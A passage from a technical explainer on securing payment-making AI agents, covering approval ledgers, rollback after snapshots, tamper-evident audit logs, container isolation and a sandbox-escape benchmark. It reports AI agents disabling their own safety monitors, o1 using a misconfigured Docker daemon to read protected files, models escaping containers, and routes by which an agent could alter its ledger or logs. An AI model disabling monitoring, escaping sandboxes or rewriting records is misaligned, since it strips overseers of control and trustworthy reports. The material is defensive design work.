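*N*(effect) ≤ *N*(admit) ≤ *N*(issue) ≤ *b*.

The first count is the number of changes in the outside world, such as payments made. The second is the number of uses the broker has started, and the third is the number the issuer has made available. Keeping one record per confirmation limits how many uses the issuer makes available, and letting only one request claim each use limits how many the broker starts.

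The bound on effects also depends on the payment service recognising repeated keys. If it does not, a retry after a lost confirmation can cause a second payment even though the ledger shows only one admitted use. The other two bounds still hold. Xu and colleagues tested a service that did not recognise repeated keys, and it produced duplicate effects.

### Services that recognise repeats

Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Stripe, a payment company, describes its version in *Idempotent requests*. Stripe saves its first response to each key and returns the same response to later requests with that key, even if the first response was an error. If the details of the request have changed, Stripe returns an error instead. The billing agent therefore couldn't retry a $500 refund as a $520 one under the same key.

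This protection can lapse after a day, because Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old and then treat a request that reuses it as new. If the billing agent stops on Friday and resumes on Monday, it could cause a second refund even if it uses the same key. After a day, the broker should look up the original payment or ask a person before it tries again.

Developers also need to check each service's own rules. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposed a standard way to attach these keys to web requests, but it was a draft set to expire in April 2026.

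The key must come from the ledger, because a model may produce a different one on each attempt. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, an open-weight model and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. After a transfer succeeded, they restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before it. In all ten runs the bank made a second transfer, because the agent had generated a new reference number. None of the ten runs without a restore produced a duplicate.

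Changing the order of acting and recording does not solve the problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and its record. When the software acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, because the restored agent could repeat the action. When it recorded the action as complete before acting, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action it had never taken. They timed the failures for the worst possible moment, so these figures do not predict how often recovery fails in practice.

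CapLease avoids this choice by using a prepared state, in which the ledger records that a payment may have started but not that it finished. Retrying with the same key resolves the uncertainty.

### Evidence for CapLease

Xu and colleagues also compared ways of controlling agents on 282 workflows. Each workflow tested four things: an unauthorized first action, a change to the action's details, a fresh token for a spent approval, and a second use of the same token. The comparison included Progent and AIRGuard, two published systems that check whether an agent may take an action, and SUDP, whose single-use grants tie the use of a secret to one operation. The table shows how often each failure occurred.

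| System | Unauthorized first action | Changed details | Fresh token | Same token again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent and AIRGuard stopped most unauthorized actions but no repeats, because they were not designed to count uses. The result for SUDP depends on the set-up. According to the SUDP paper, a new grant normally needs a new signature from the user's device, so repeats should get through only where another component can create new grants from an old confirmation.

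The last row is the most useful for a company choosing a design. CapLease gives the component that carries out the action a signed description of the authorization. The Server Ledger keeps the same records and follows the same steps, but leaves the description on the server and hands out only a reference. The two performed equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the token's format. A company could keep such a record in an ordinary transactional database. The signed description is mainly a convenience when separate components need to see what an authorization covers.

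The researchers also killed and restarted the software in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve points of failure. When the service recognised repeats, no spent use became available again and no action happened twice. CapLease still allowed all 1,128 legitimate budget configurations to use their full budgets. Its three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

CapLease still has to recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing. In a test with 27 high-risk tools, general rules missed 13.9% of equivalent requests, while rules written for each tool missed 0.9%. The tool descriptions must also be correct. When the researchers gave read-only labels to tools that change things, 97.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

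Refusals can leave an agent stuck. In 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal. They safely completed 37 when the refusal included a structured reason, and 55 when the system also used that reason to guide a new plan. A broker that refuses a second refund should therefore tell the agent that the first refund has already been paid.

The most important assumption in Xu and colleagues' proof is that nobody can return the ledger to an earlier state. The crash tests do not remove the need for this assumption, because killing a process leaves its disk unchanged. Restoring an old copy of the disk removes every receipt written since the copy was made.

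### Approvals tied to one object

An approval must also cover the same thing when the agent uses it as when the person gave it. CapLease identifies an action by its arguments, but a file name in those arguments may later point to a different file. In Zero-Trust Agent Cells, Commey ties each approval to one agent, one tool, the exact arguments and the object they refer to. When the agent presents the approval, the broker checks again which object the arguments refer to, and refuses if anything has changed. An approval expires after ten minutes.

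For changes to a Git repository, the approval also records the current branch, the latest commit and the staged changes. Commey added these checks after finding two flaws in an earlier version of the prototype. In one, an approval to read a harmless certificate could be used to read a file of secrets. In the other, an approval to commit a spelling correction could also be used to commit a back door added afterwards. Without the checks, two more of the attacks in Commey's test suite succeeded. The protection is weaker for operations such as merges, which depend on branches or files that the approval does not record.

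The approval store is outside the agent's sandbox, but trusted programs could still damage it by accident. A reviewer's program might read the store just before the broker marks an approval as spent, then save its outdated copy over the broker's change. Commey prevents this with a lock, which makes each program finish reading and updating the store before another can start.

The broker separately protects against copied requests. Each request contains a random number that the agent may use only once. Before accepting the request, the broker adds the number to a replay log and waits for the operating system to write it to disk. A copied request therefore fails even if the broker has restarted since accepting the original. The broker also rejects requests more than 30 seconds old, so it needs to keep each number only briefly.

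The main delay is waiting for the disk. Authentication, including the write, takes 3.6 of the roughly 4 milliseconds needed for the simplest request. Keeping the numbers only in memory would be faster, but the broker would lose them when it restarted.

The approval store blocks a new request for the same refund, because the first request has already used up the approval. The replay log would not catch the new request, which would have its own number. But Commey's design has no equivalent of CapLease's prepared state, so if the system crashes after using up an approval, someone must find out whether the action happened before approving it again.

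### How a restore revives spent approvals

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its operators can save a snapshot of its disk, and often its memory, and restore that snapshot after a failure. Suppose the company keeps its approval ledger inside such a machine.

| Time | Event | Approval 31 in the ledger | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The employee approves the refund | Issued | $0 |
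| 9:05 | The operator saves a snapshot | Issued | $0 |
| 9:10 | The broker makes the refund | Committed | $500 |
| 9:30 | The machine fails and the operator restores the snapshot | Issued | $500 |
| 9:35 | The agent asks again and the broker pays | Committed | $1,000 |

The restored ledger, like an outdated checkpoint, is genuine and passes integrity checks, as Sommer, Misono and colleagues explain in *CVM-Store* (2026). Restoring an ordinary backup causes the same problem, and the gap may be larger.

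A more complete snapshot can make the error harder to notice. Wu and colleagues tested five systems for saving and restoring agents. Those that saved only part of an agent's state often restored a conversation that did not match the files. Whole-machine snapshots avoided this mismatch in every test. But if the snapshot also includes the ledger, then after a restore the agent, the broker and the ledger all show the refund as still due, and only the payment service has a record that it was paid.

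A stable key can prevent the second refund in the table, but only if the payment service still has the key stored. The restored record keeps its number, so the broker calculates the same *k*. This may still fail if the operator restores a snapshot from before 9:00, because the ledger could then give the approval a new record number and therefore a new key.

Withdrawn approvals are a separate problem. If the employee cancels the refund at 9:10 and the operator then restores the 9:05 snapshot, the approval becomes valid again. The payment service has never received the approval's key, so it will make the payment.

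Such failures have occurred in real software. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, HashiCorp's store for passwords and keys, in which restoring a snapshot brought back a single-use token that could no longer be revoked. They also found reports of repeated actions or related faults in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in one of these frameworks, LangGraph, where a single approval led to two payments after a recovery.

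Ordinary tests of agents may overlook the problem. A restored agent lost track of a lasting outside effect in only 2.3% of Wu and colleagues' 1,735 test runs, mainly because few of the tasks had such effects. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back an agent's state. It argues that a restore should follow the same rule as any other change and never give the agent more authority.

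### Keeping the ledger current

The simplest remedy is to keep the ledger on another machine, outside any snapshot or backup that operators restore with the agent. The restored broker then looks up approval 31 in the ledger, where it is marked as spent. The lookup takes little time compared with a person's approval of a refund. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a system unrelated to the proof checker of the same name, holds each new encrypted web connection until an outside ledger has recorded it, which added 259 milliseconds per connection on average.

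An external ledger can still lose receipts if its own disk fails and someone restores a backup. The host can detect this with a counter that can only increase. It numbers each version of the ledger and raises the counter to match. If the restored ledger is at version 841 and the counter is at 842, at least one change is missing. The counter must be stored outside the backup, or restoring the ledger will roll back the counter too.

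Some processors have provided such counters in hardware. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how programs use the counters in SGX, an Intel feature that protects part of a program's memory. A program raises its counter and stores the new value with its encrypted state. This method alone is not enough if the program moves to another machine but the counter cannot.

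Hardware counters are also slow and fragile. According to Sommer and colleagues, an SGX counter takes 60 to 250 milliseconds to update and can wear out within days. Confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host, have no built-in counter, so they need an outside service to keep one, which typically adds 1 to 76 milliseconds per update. As Abdollahi and colleagues also point out, the memory protection does not extend to the disk.

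Another option is storage with built-in rollback detection. CVM-Store, by Sommer and colleagues, attaches counter values to the data it writes and checks them against an outside service. To save time, it can batch many writes and update the service once per batch. After a crash, the host can roll the storage back no further than the last confirmed batch, which loses at most one or two batches, depending on the setting.

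Losing a batch may be acceptable for ordinary files, but a lost batch of approvals could include the record of a refund already under way. The broker should therefore contact the payment service only after the outside service has confirmed the batch containing the prepared record.

*Rollbaccine* (2025) goes beyond detecting a missing receipt and can recover it. It copies disk writes to other machines and uses the copies to repair a disk that has gone back to an earlier state. Applications need no changes, but at least one machine must still have the missing data.

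| Remedy | What happens after someone restores an old copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| External ledger | The restored broker sees that the approval is spent | Someone may restore the ledger itself from a backup |
| Counter that only rises | The host detects that the ledger is out of date | The counter cannot recover missing receipts |
| Storage that detects rollback | The storage rejects outdated data | Recent writes may be lost if the system confirms them in batches |
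| Storage copied to other machines | The system recovers the missing writes | At least one other machine must still have them |

Zheng and colleagues propose having a second model compare each request made after a restore with a log of earlier actions. If the request matches a completed action, the system would return the old result. They have not built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deceived. The log would also need protection from rollback, so the proposal can supplement the other remedies but cannot replace them.

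For the billing company, a database on a separate server and a payment service that recognises repeats would cover most failures. If the company restores that database from a backup, it should cancel every approval that appears unspent. Employees can then check the payment service's records and reapprove only the refunds that customers have not received.

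## Audit records the agent cannot rewrite

Employees who check old refunds after a restore need to know what the broker did. The approval ledger can block a second payment, while an audit log lets employees reconstruct who requested a payment, which rule allowed it and what happened next. The log is of little use for this if the agent under investigation could edit it.

A tamper-proof log prevents changes, while a tamper-evident log may allow them but ensures that a later check will reveal them. The same log can be one or the other depending on who is trying to change it. If the agent can add records but cannot open the file, the log is tamper-proof against the agent. An administrator of the machine can still edit the file, so the company also needs a way to detect edits.

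### A chain of three records

Most tamper-evident logs use a hash chain, in which the digest of each record also covers the digest of the record before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *r*ᵢ).

Here *r*ᵢ is the content of record *i*, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Kodathala builds the aiAuthZ gateway's log this way. The table shows a chain for the refund, with invented four-character digests instead of the usual 64-character ones.

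| No. | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee approves refund 31: $500 to customer 2206 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Broker authorizes refund 31: $500 to customer 2206, policy version 8 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Payment service confirms refund 31 | 7be2 | d905 |

Suppose an intruder changes the amount in record 2 to $50. The checking program recomputes that record's digest, gets 19f0 where the log has 7be2, and reports a mismatch. If the intruder also replaces the stored digest with 19f0, record 2 passes, but record 3 still contains 7be2 as the previous digest, so the check fails there.

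An intruder who recomputes record 3 as well produces a chain with no errors. Commey prevents this in Zero-Trust Agent Cells by having the broker sign every record, since the intruder cannot sign the altered records without the broker's key. Kodathala's remedy is to keep a copy of the latest digest, d905, somewhere else, which would reveal the change because the rewritten chain would end in a different digest.

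### Cutting off the end

Deleting record 2 leaves a gap in the numbering, but deleting record 3, the last one, does not. Records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, with any signatures intact, because neither record depends on what came later. An employee would see an authorized refund with no confirmation, might conclude that the payment had failed, and could approve another.

Comparing the log with the saved digest also detects this, because the shortened log ends in 7be2 and the company's copy is d905. Restoring an old backup of the log has the same effect as cutting off its end, so the same comparison detects it.

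The copy must be recent and kept where nobody who can edit the log can reach it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) extends a common design that chains records locally and periodically publishes a digest on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. An intruder could still remove records added since the last publication. Commey's broker avoids this gap by returning the digest and signature of every record to the agent as a receipt, but a hijacked agent can discard its receipts. The company should therefore also send the latest digest to its own outside storage, at least after every payment.

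### Recording before and after the action

A log can also lack a record because the software crashed before writing it. Commey's broker reduces this risk by recording the authorization before it acts and the result afterwards. If it cannot record the authorization, it does not act, so a full disk stops the agent's work instead of leading to unrecorded payments. The broker also records requests it refuses and requests waiting for a person's decision.

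If the second write fails, the broker reports the failure but cannot undo the payment. An authorization without a result, like CapLease's prepared state, therefore leaves the outcome unknown. When the broker starts, it verifies the whole chain and adds nothing to the log if it is damaged.

This order survives a power cut only if the authorization has reached the disk before the payment begins. Commey's prototype can wait for the disk after each audit record, but this option was off during the speed tests. A company that handles payments should turn it on and accept a longer delay than the tests showed.

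Each record also needs enough detail to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that falls short because it shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data. For a refund, the record needs at least the customer, the amount and the payment service's reference number. A digest of the request is not a full substitute for these details, because an investigator can use it to check a guess about the request's contents but not to recover them.

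### Where to keep the log

The simplest place to keep the audit log is beside the broker on the agent's own machine, under an account the agent cannot use, as Commey's prototype does. The log is protected as long as the kernel keeps the two accounts separate. Anyone who takes over the machine gets both the log and the key that signs it.

Records stored under an account elsewhere survive the loss of the machine. Some cloud storage services refuse to overwrite or delete a file before a set date, and Kodathala suggests using one for the latest digest. But the company still controls that account. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's own trust domain still requires trusting the operator. This may not matter for an internal investigation, but a customer who disputes a refund has less reason to accept the company's own log as proof.

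A public log reduces that dependence. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea from the chained timestamps of Haber and Stornetta to Certificate Transparency, which brought append-only public logs into use across the internet. These logs combine digests in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single digest covers every record. Proving that a log of a million records contains a particular one takes about 20 digests. Independent witnesses can sign the final digest, which makes it hard for the log's operator to change past records unnoticed. Since anyone can read such a log, companies should publish digests or encrypted records and keep the sensitive text elsewhere.

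Finally, the service that receives the agent's request can write and sign the record itself.

| Where the record comes from or stays | What it protects against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Broker on the same machine | Edits by the agent | Whoever controls the machine can rewrite the log |
| Append-only storage under another account | Edits by the agent or anyone on its machine | The storage account's administrators may be able to interfere |
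| Public log with witnesses | Unnoticed edits by the company or the log's operator | The company can leave records out, and the operator can withhold them |
| Receipt signed by the receiving service | False records by the agent or the company | The service can issue a false receipt or none |

### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello for such receipts. For the refund, it would work as follows.

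1. The company gives the agent an access token that contains the company's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
2. The payment service checks the token and makes or refuses the refund. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and digests of the request and the response.
3. The service encrypts the receipt with the company's key, signs it with its own, and publishes it in a public log.
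4. The company searches the log for a digest of the token, checks each signature and decrypts the receipts.

The agent cannot forge a receipt because it never holds the service's signing key. Someone who stole that key could backdate a false receipt, so Sello checks whether the key was still valid when the log accepted the entry and ignores the time written in the receipt. In Figuera's benchmark, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the network delay of reaching a real log. The service can publish the receipt after answering the agent, so that delay need not slow the refund.

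The main obstacle is that no service issues these receipts as of 2026, according to Figuera, who acknowledges that services currently have no reason to take part. The protocol also allows a log that holds twenty matching receipts to return only ten, and all ten will pass every check. To guard against this, the company could download the whole log, require services to publish in several logs, or use a log that signs a statement that its answer is complete, but Sello's first version does none of these.

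The billing company doesn't have to wait for the protocol. Its payment service already records every refund, and the agent cannot edit those records. They may lack Sello's cryptographic proof, but the company can still use them to find refunds missing from its own log.

### What an intact log can leave out

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a record after it was written, but not whether the record was false to begin with. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by making a coding agent's harness write false records into a hash chain. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness, which recorded the harness's exchanges with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Comparing that ledger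 with the harness's records exposed all 28 falsehoods.

Records can also have gaps without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although each of those records looked complete.

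Careful reading does not reliably reveal changes to such records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked models and people to judge them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the genuine ones. Three human readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the alterations. An automatic comparison with the outside ledger did far better. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, in runs with a model the researchers had not used before and with comparison rules fixed in advance.

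The comparison has to run in both directions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) expresses this as an equation. Let *D* be the collection of changes that actually happened, and *S* the collection of actions that the log lists as approved and carried out. The log passes if

*D* = *S*,

counting repeats. A refund in the payment service's account with no match in the log means that something bypassed the broker or that a record is missing. A refund in the log with no match in the account means that the payment failed or the record is false.

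Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why the agent's log alone can never settle such questions. Suppose the company claims that an employee approves every refund. If the agent makes an additional, unapproved refund and leaves it out of the log, the log is the same as it would be if the claim were true. Any rule based only on the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, so a verdict of "true" would sometimes be wrong. One proven exception refutes the claim, but supporting it requires independent records that would have revealed any exception.

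Even those records may not identify who acted. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails while the mail server shows four from the same account. Either the agent or a person who shares the account may have sent the fourth. The billing agent's broker should therefore have a payment account that nobody else uses.

A second record cannot reveal an action that neither recorder captured, such as a payment through a service the company does not monitor. It also cannot establish why the agent acted. A transcript may contain the model's explanation, but it proves only that the model produced those words. Similarly, an approval record shows that an employee consented, but not what the employee understood.

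As with stored memories, an unaltered record can still contain a false statement from the agent, such as a wrong reason for a refund. The log should therefore mark which fields came from the agent and which came from the broker or the payment service.

Records of effects are more reliable here than records of conversation. In another of Dai and colleagues' tests, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result appeared in both the harness's record and the ledger of model traffic. The operating system's record of how the test process ended showed the failure in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

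### Current practice and monitoring

Few agent projects keep records of this quality. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu Wei, 2026) examined 70 publicly available projects from a list fixed in March 2026.

| Audit records | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| No record of security events | 40% |
| Basic text logs | 35% |
| Structured records of actions, actors and times | 20% |
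| Tamper-evident records | 5% |

The last row represents only three or four projects. The sample was broad but not random, and AI agents helped to read the code. Human reviewers rechecked 15 projects and initially agreed with 94% of the entries. Dai and colleagues applied a stricter test and found that none of 16 frameworks kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a NIST centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents.

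Someone also has to notice what is in the log. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during ordinary coding work and, in other cases, had launched software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The settings that determine which events raise an alert therefore belong with the policy, where the agent cannot change them, and so does the requirement to run under monitoring. The component that starts programs can block any program that would run without its monitor. A separate machine can raise an alert when expected records stop arriving, since missing records might otherwise be taken to mean that nothing happened.

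### Deletion without breaking the chain

An audit log of refunds contains personal data, and the complaints it quotes may contain more. Data-protection law can require the company to delete such data on request, while other rules require it to keep records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Zhao says this requirement starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and Figuera notes that Article 26 adds a six-month retention duty for organisations that use high-risk systems. A billing agent may not count as high-risk. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection, so the company can choose whether to use a hash chain.

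Deleting a whole record would break the chain. Kodathala avoids this by storing sensitive text in encrypted form and calculating each record's digest from a digest of that text. When the retention period ends, or a customer asks for deletion, the gateway erases the encrypted text and leaves the rest of the record. The chain still passes its check, and the log still shows what decision was made. The gateway also records the erasure, which matters because erasure can be used to destroy evidence. For the same reason, the agent must be unable to trigger it.

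The remaining digest may still reveal the erased text. If the text was only a customer number and an amount, a person with access to the log could calculate the digest of every likely combination and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before calculating the digest prevents this, provided the company erases the random value too. The company must also erase the text from its backups. Whether what remains still counts as personal data is a legal question.

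Public logs make deletion harder because the company cannot withdraw an entry. Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone can see which service signed each one and which receipts share a token. The company could destroy its decryption key, but this would make every customer's receipts unreadable at once.

Keeping personal data out of the permanent record is easier than removing it later. Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed for the check. For refunds, these could be the approval number, the amount and the payment reference. The customer's name and complaint can stay in the billing records, where the company can delete them without altering the chain.

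## Containers, operating-system sandboxes and gVisor

If the billing company keeps its audit log, approval ledger and policy on the agent's machine, their protection depends on the kernel, which constantly handles requests from the agent's commands. Many developers therefore put the agent in a container, a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. A container limits what the agent can see and request, but the host's kernel still handles every request.

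### How Linux builds a container

Linux has no single container feature. Container software such as Docker combines several kernel features, each of which restricts something different.

A namespace limits what a group of processes can see by giving them what looks like their own copy of something the whole machine shares. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight kinds, for mounts, process numbers, networks, user accounts, host names, message queues, clocks and control groups. With its own mount namespace, the billing agent sees only the directories the operator has placed in its container. With its own process namespace, it cannot see the broker running on the same machine.

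Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container consumes. They can stop a runaway test from taking down the broker along with the agent. However, according to Docker's security documentation, they do not prevent one container from accessing another's data.

Linux also divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into capabilities, such as loading new code into the kernel or changing network settings. Docker keeps only a short list of them, so root inside a container has far less power than root on the host. A user namespace can limit the container's root further by mapping it to an ordinary account on the host, but Docker leaves this off by default.

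A filter called seccomp limits which system calls a process may make. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls. Docker describes it as "moderately protective" because it also has to let most applications run. Some calls are blocked because attackers had used them to break out of containers.

### Sandboxes around single commands

The sandboxes built into coding agents use some of the same kernel features on a smaller scale, as Codex does with bubblewrap on Linux. Landlock and Seatbelt path rules are similar in that the kernel also enforces them.

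A command sandbox usually leaves the host's programs and most of its files visible and restricts what the command can change. A container shows only the files in its image, a packaged file tree, and whatever else the operator adds. A command sandbox covers only shell commands, while a container can also hold the harness, its file tools and its local tool servers, so the same limits apply to edits made with the file tool and through the shell. But if the harness runs in the container, its transcript and credentials are in there with the agent's commands unless the operator stores them elsewhere.

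Both kinds of sandbox have weaknesses. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* cites a 2026 flaw that allowed escapes from a command sandbox on several platforms, and notes that containers still share the host's kernel.

### The shared kernel

A flaw in the code that handles any permitted system call may let a process take control of the kernel. Namespaces, filters and account permissions then no longer restrain that process, because the kernel enforces them. The agent could rewrite the ledger, policy and audit log, and read the key that signs the log.

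Two flaws from 2026 show the difficulty. Researchers disclosed the first, Copy Fail, on April 29, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws. It let an ordinary user become root on most Linux distributions. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) advised administrators to patch shared machines and container hosts as soon as possible. Docker's default filter now blocks the part of the kernel's interface the attack needed.

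A filter is less useful against the second flaw, GhostLock. Whittaker (2026) reports in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* that it gave an ordinary user root access in about five seconds, with a 97% success rate, and could also allow escapes from containers. The flaw is in code that Linux programs widely use to coordinate their threads. Blocking calls to this code would break much of the software an agent needs, so administrators have to update the kernel.

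AI tools helped to find both flaws, and they are making such discoveries much cheaper. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a single scan in which agents running an unreleased OpenAI model built working attacks on 948 flaws. Each attack gave root access, at an average cost of about $1,280. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 published kernel vulnerabilities since the start of 2026. Depthfirst also found that major Linux distributions were slow to ship fixes, and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary.

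Docker, by contrast, still describes its containers as quite secure by default. Many of the kernel flaws in the large totals can't be reached from an ordinary container. For example, one flaw that Cybernews describes requires the right to administer the network, which Docker does not grant by default. Whether a container is enough also depends on the threat. It works well against an agent that deletes the wrong directory, but is much weaker against planted text that leads the agent to run a ready-made kernel attack, especially on a machine that is missing updates.

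### Three places for the refund ledger

Suppose the billing agent runs in a Docker container on a Linux server. The ledger shows that the broker has paid refund 31, and the agent must not be able to change that entry. The company could mount the ledger's directory into the agent's container, or keep the ledger in a second container or in a service on the host.

| Where the ledger is | What must fail before the agent can change it |
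|---|---|
| Directory mounted read-write in the agent's container | Nothing |
| Directory mounted read-only in the agent's container | The kernel or the container's configuration |
| Second container on the same host | The kernel, either container's configuration, or the broker |
| Host service reached through a socket | The kernel, the container's configuration, or the broker |

With a read-write mount, the agent can mark refund 31 as unspent by editing a file. File permissions may not prevent this, because under Docker's default settings, an agent that is root in its container is also treated as root by the host when it opens a mounted file.

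A read-only mount makes the kernel refuse edits made through it. This suits the policy, which the agent may read, but not the payment key, which it should not. The operator must also check that no other mount gives the agent a writable path to the same files.

The broker and the ledger have their own file tree in the second container, and the agent has no path to it. The agent may still be able to reach them over the network, which is easier to overlook. Docker compares the containers on one host to computers on the same switch, which can contact each other unless the operator restricts them. If the ledger is a database that accepts connections without a password, the agent can connect and change the entry. The company should therefore let the agent's container reach only the broker's address.

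In the last arrangement, the broker runs directly on the host and listens on a Unix socket, a special file through which programs on one machine exchange messages. The company mounts only the socket in the agent's container, so the agent can ask the broker to spend approval 31 but cannot open the ledger. gVisor is a sandbox that takes over part of the kernel's role, and its *Security Model* warns that an attacker who can exploit a flaw in a host service does not need to escape the container.

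The company would lose its ledger to such a flaw in either of the last two arrangements. However, code that takes over a broker in a container is still confined there, while code that takes over a host service has all the rights of that service's account. The second container is therefore slightly safer if its network rules are tight. A broker on the host should at least run under its own account, without root's powers.

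### Settings that remove the separation

Three common settings let an agent change the host without exploiting a flaw in any software.

The first is a writable mount that covers too much of the host. Docker lets an operator mount any host directory, including the root directory, and the container can then alter the host's files without restriction. Mounting the host's settings as writable is nearly as dangerous, because programs on the host will act on whatever the agent writes there.

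A privileged container has almost all of root's powers and access to the host's devices, including the disk that holds the ledger. Operators sometimes choose this mode because a program needs direct access to hardware. The container still has its own namespaces, but the agent has permission to bypass them.

Access to the container manager has the same result. Docker's manager, a background program called the daemon, normally runs as root and starts whatever containers its callers describe. If a developer gives an agent access to the daemon so that it can build and test containers, the agent could also request a container with the host's whole disk mounted, and the daemon would treat this as a normal request. Docker therefore advises letting only trusted users control the daemon. The refund broker can also listen on a Unix socket, but the daemon is more dangerous because a request to it can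 give the caller control of the whole machine, while a request to the broker can only use up an approval.

An agent may find such an opening on its own. During a hacking exercise in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker daemon on the test machine and used it to read protected files.

These mistakes are easier to fix than kernel flaws because the operator controls the settings. Docker can run its daemon without root privileges. An agent that must build containers can have its own container manager, as in Docker's Sandboxes. *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* (Sekaran and Selajev) describes these as small virtual machines, each with a separate kernel and a private Docker engine.

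### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how often models can escape from a container with a known weakness. Its test, SandboxEscapeBench, comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In each of its 18 scenarios, the model works inside a container and succeeds if it retrieves text stored outside. The container runs in a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still confined. The researchers told the models to escape but did not reveal the weakness, and they planned five runs per scenario.

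Eight scenarios, including the three described above, involve misconfigurations. Five involve kernel flaws that became public between 2016 and 2022, and the other five involve flaws in container software. The table groups the results for eight of the thirteen models into these three categories.

| Model | Misconfigurations | Kernel flaws | Flaws in container software | All 18 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
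| Claude Mythos Preview | 98% | 84% | 64% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 60% | 28% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 48% | 28% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 64% | 24% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 24% | 0% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 20% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The other five models, which were smaller or had openly available weights, succeeded in 10% to 28% of runs overall. They never exploited a flaw in the kernel or in container software.

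Most of the large models could already exploit nearly every misconfiguration when AISI announced the benchmark on March 23, 2026. The first four models in the table, released within about two months of the announcement, did much better on kernel flaws. Part of the gain may come from a higher limit on tokens (pieces of text), which was 100 million per run for these four and 2.5 million for the earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's attack had broken it. Its score may therefore understate its skill, although in real use a crash would also end the attempt and could alert the operator.

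Willingness also affected the scores. GPT-5.2 stopped trying in 92% of the runs it failed, so its low success rates are weak evidence that it lacked the ability. Many of the earlier runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

Newer models have surpassed all thirteen, so the rates probably understate what current agents could do in these scenarios. The rates don't measure how often an agent would escape from a well-run container, because the researchers added every weakness on purpose, nobody was monitoring the models, and a patched, carefully configured container would have none of the 18 weaknesses. But the benchmark also leaves out previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI's agents found in large numbers later in the year.

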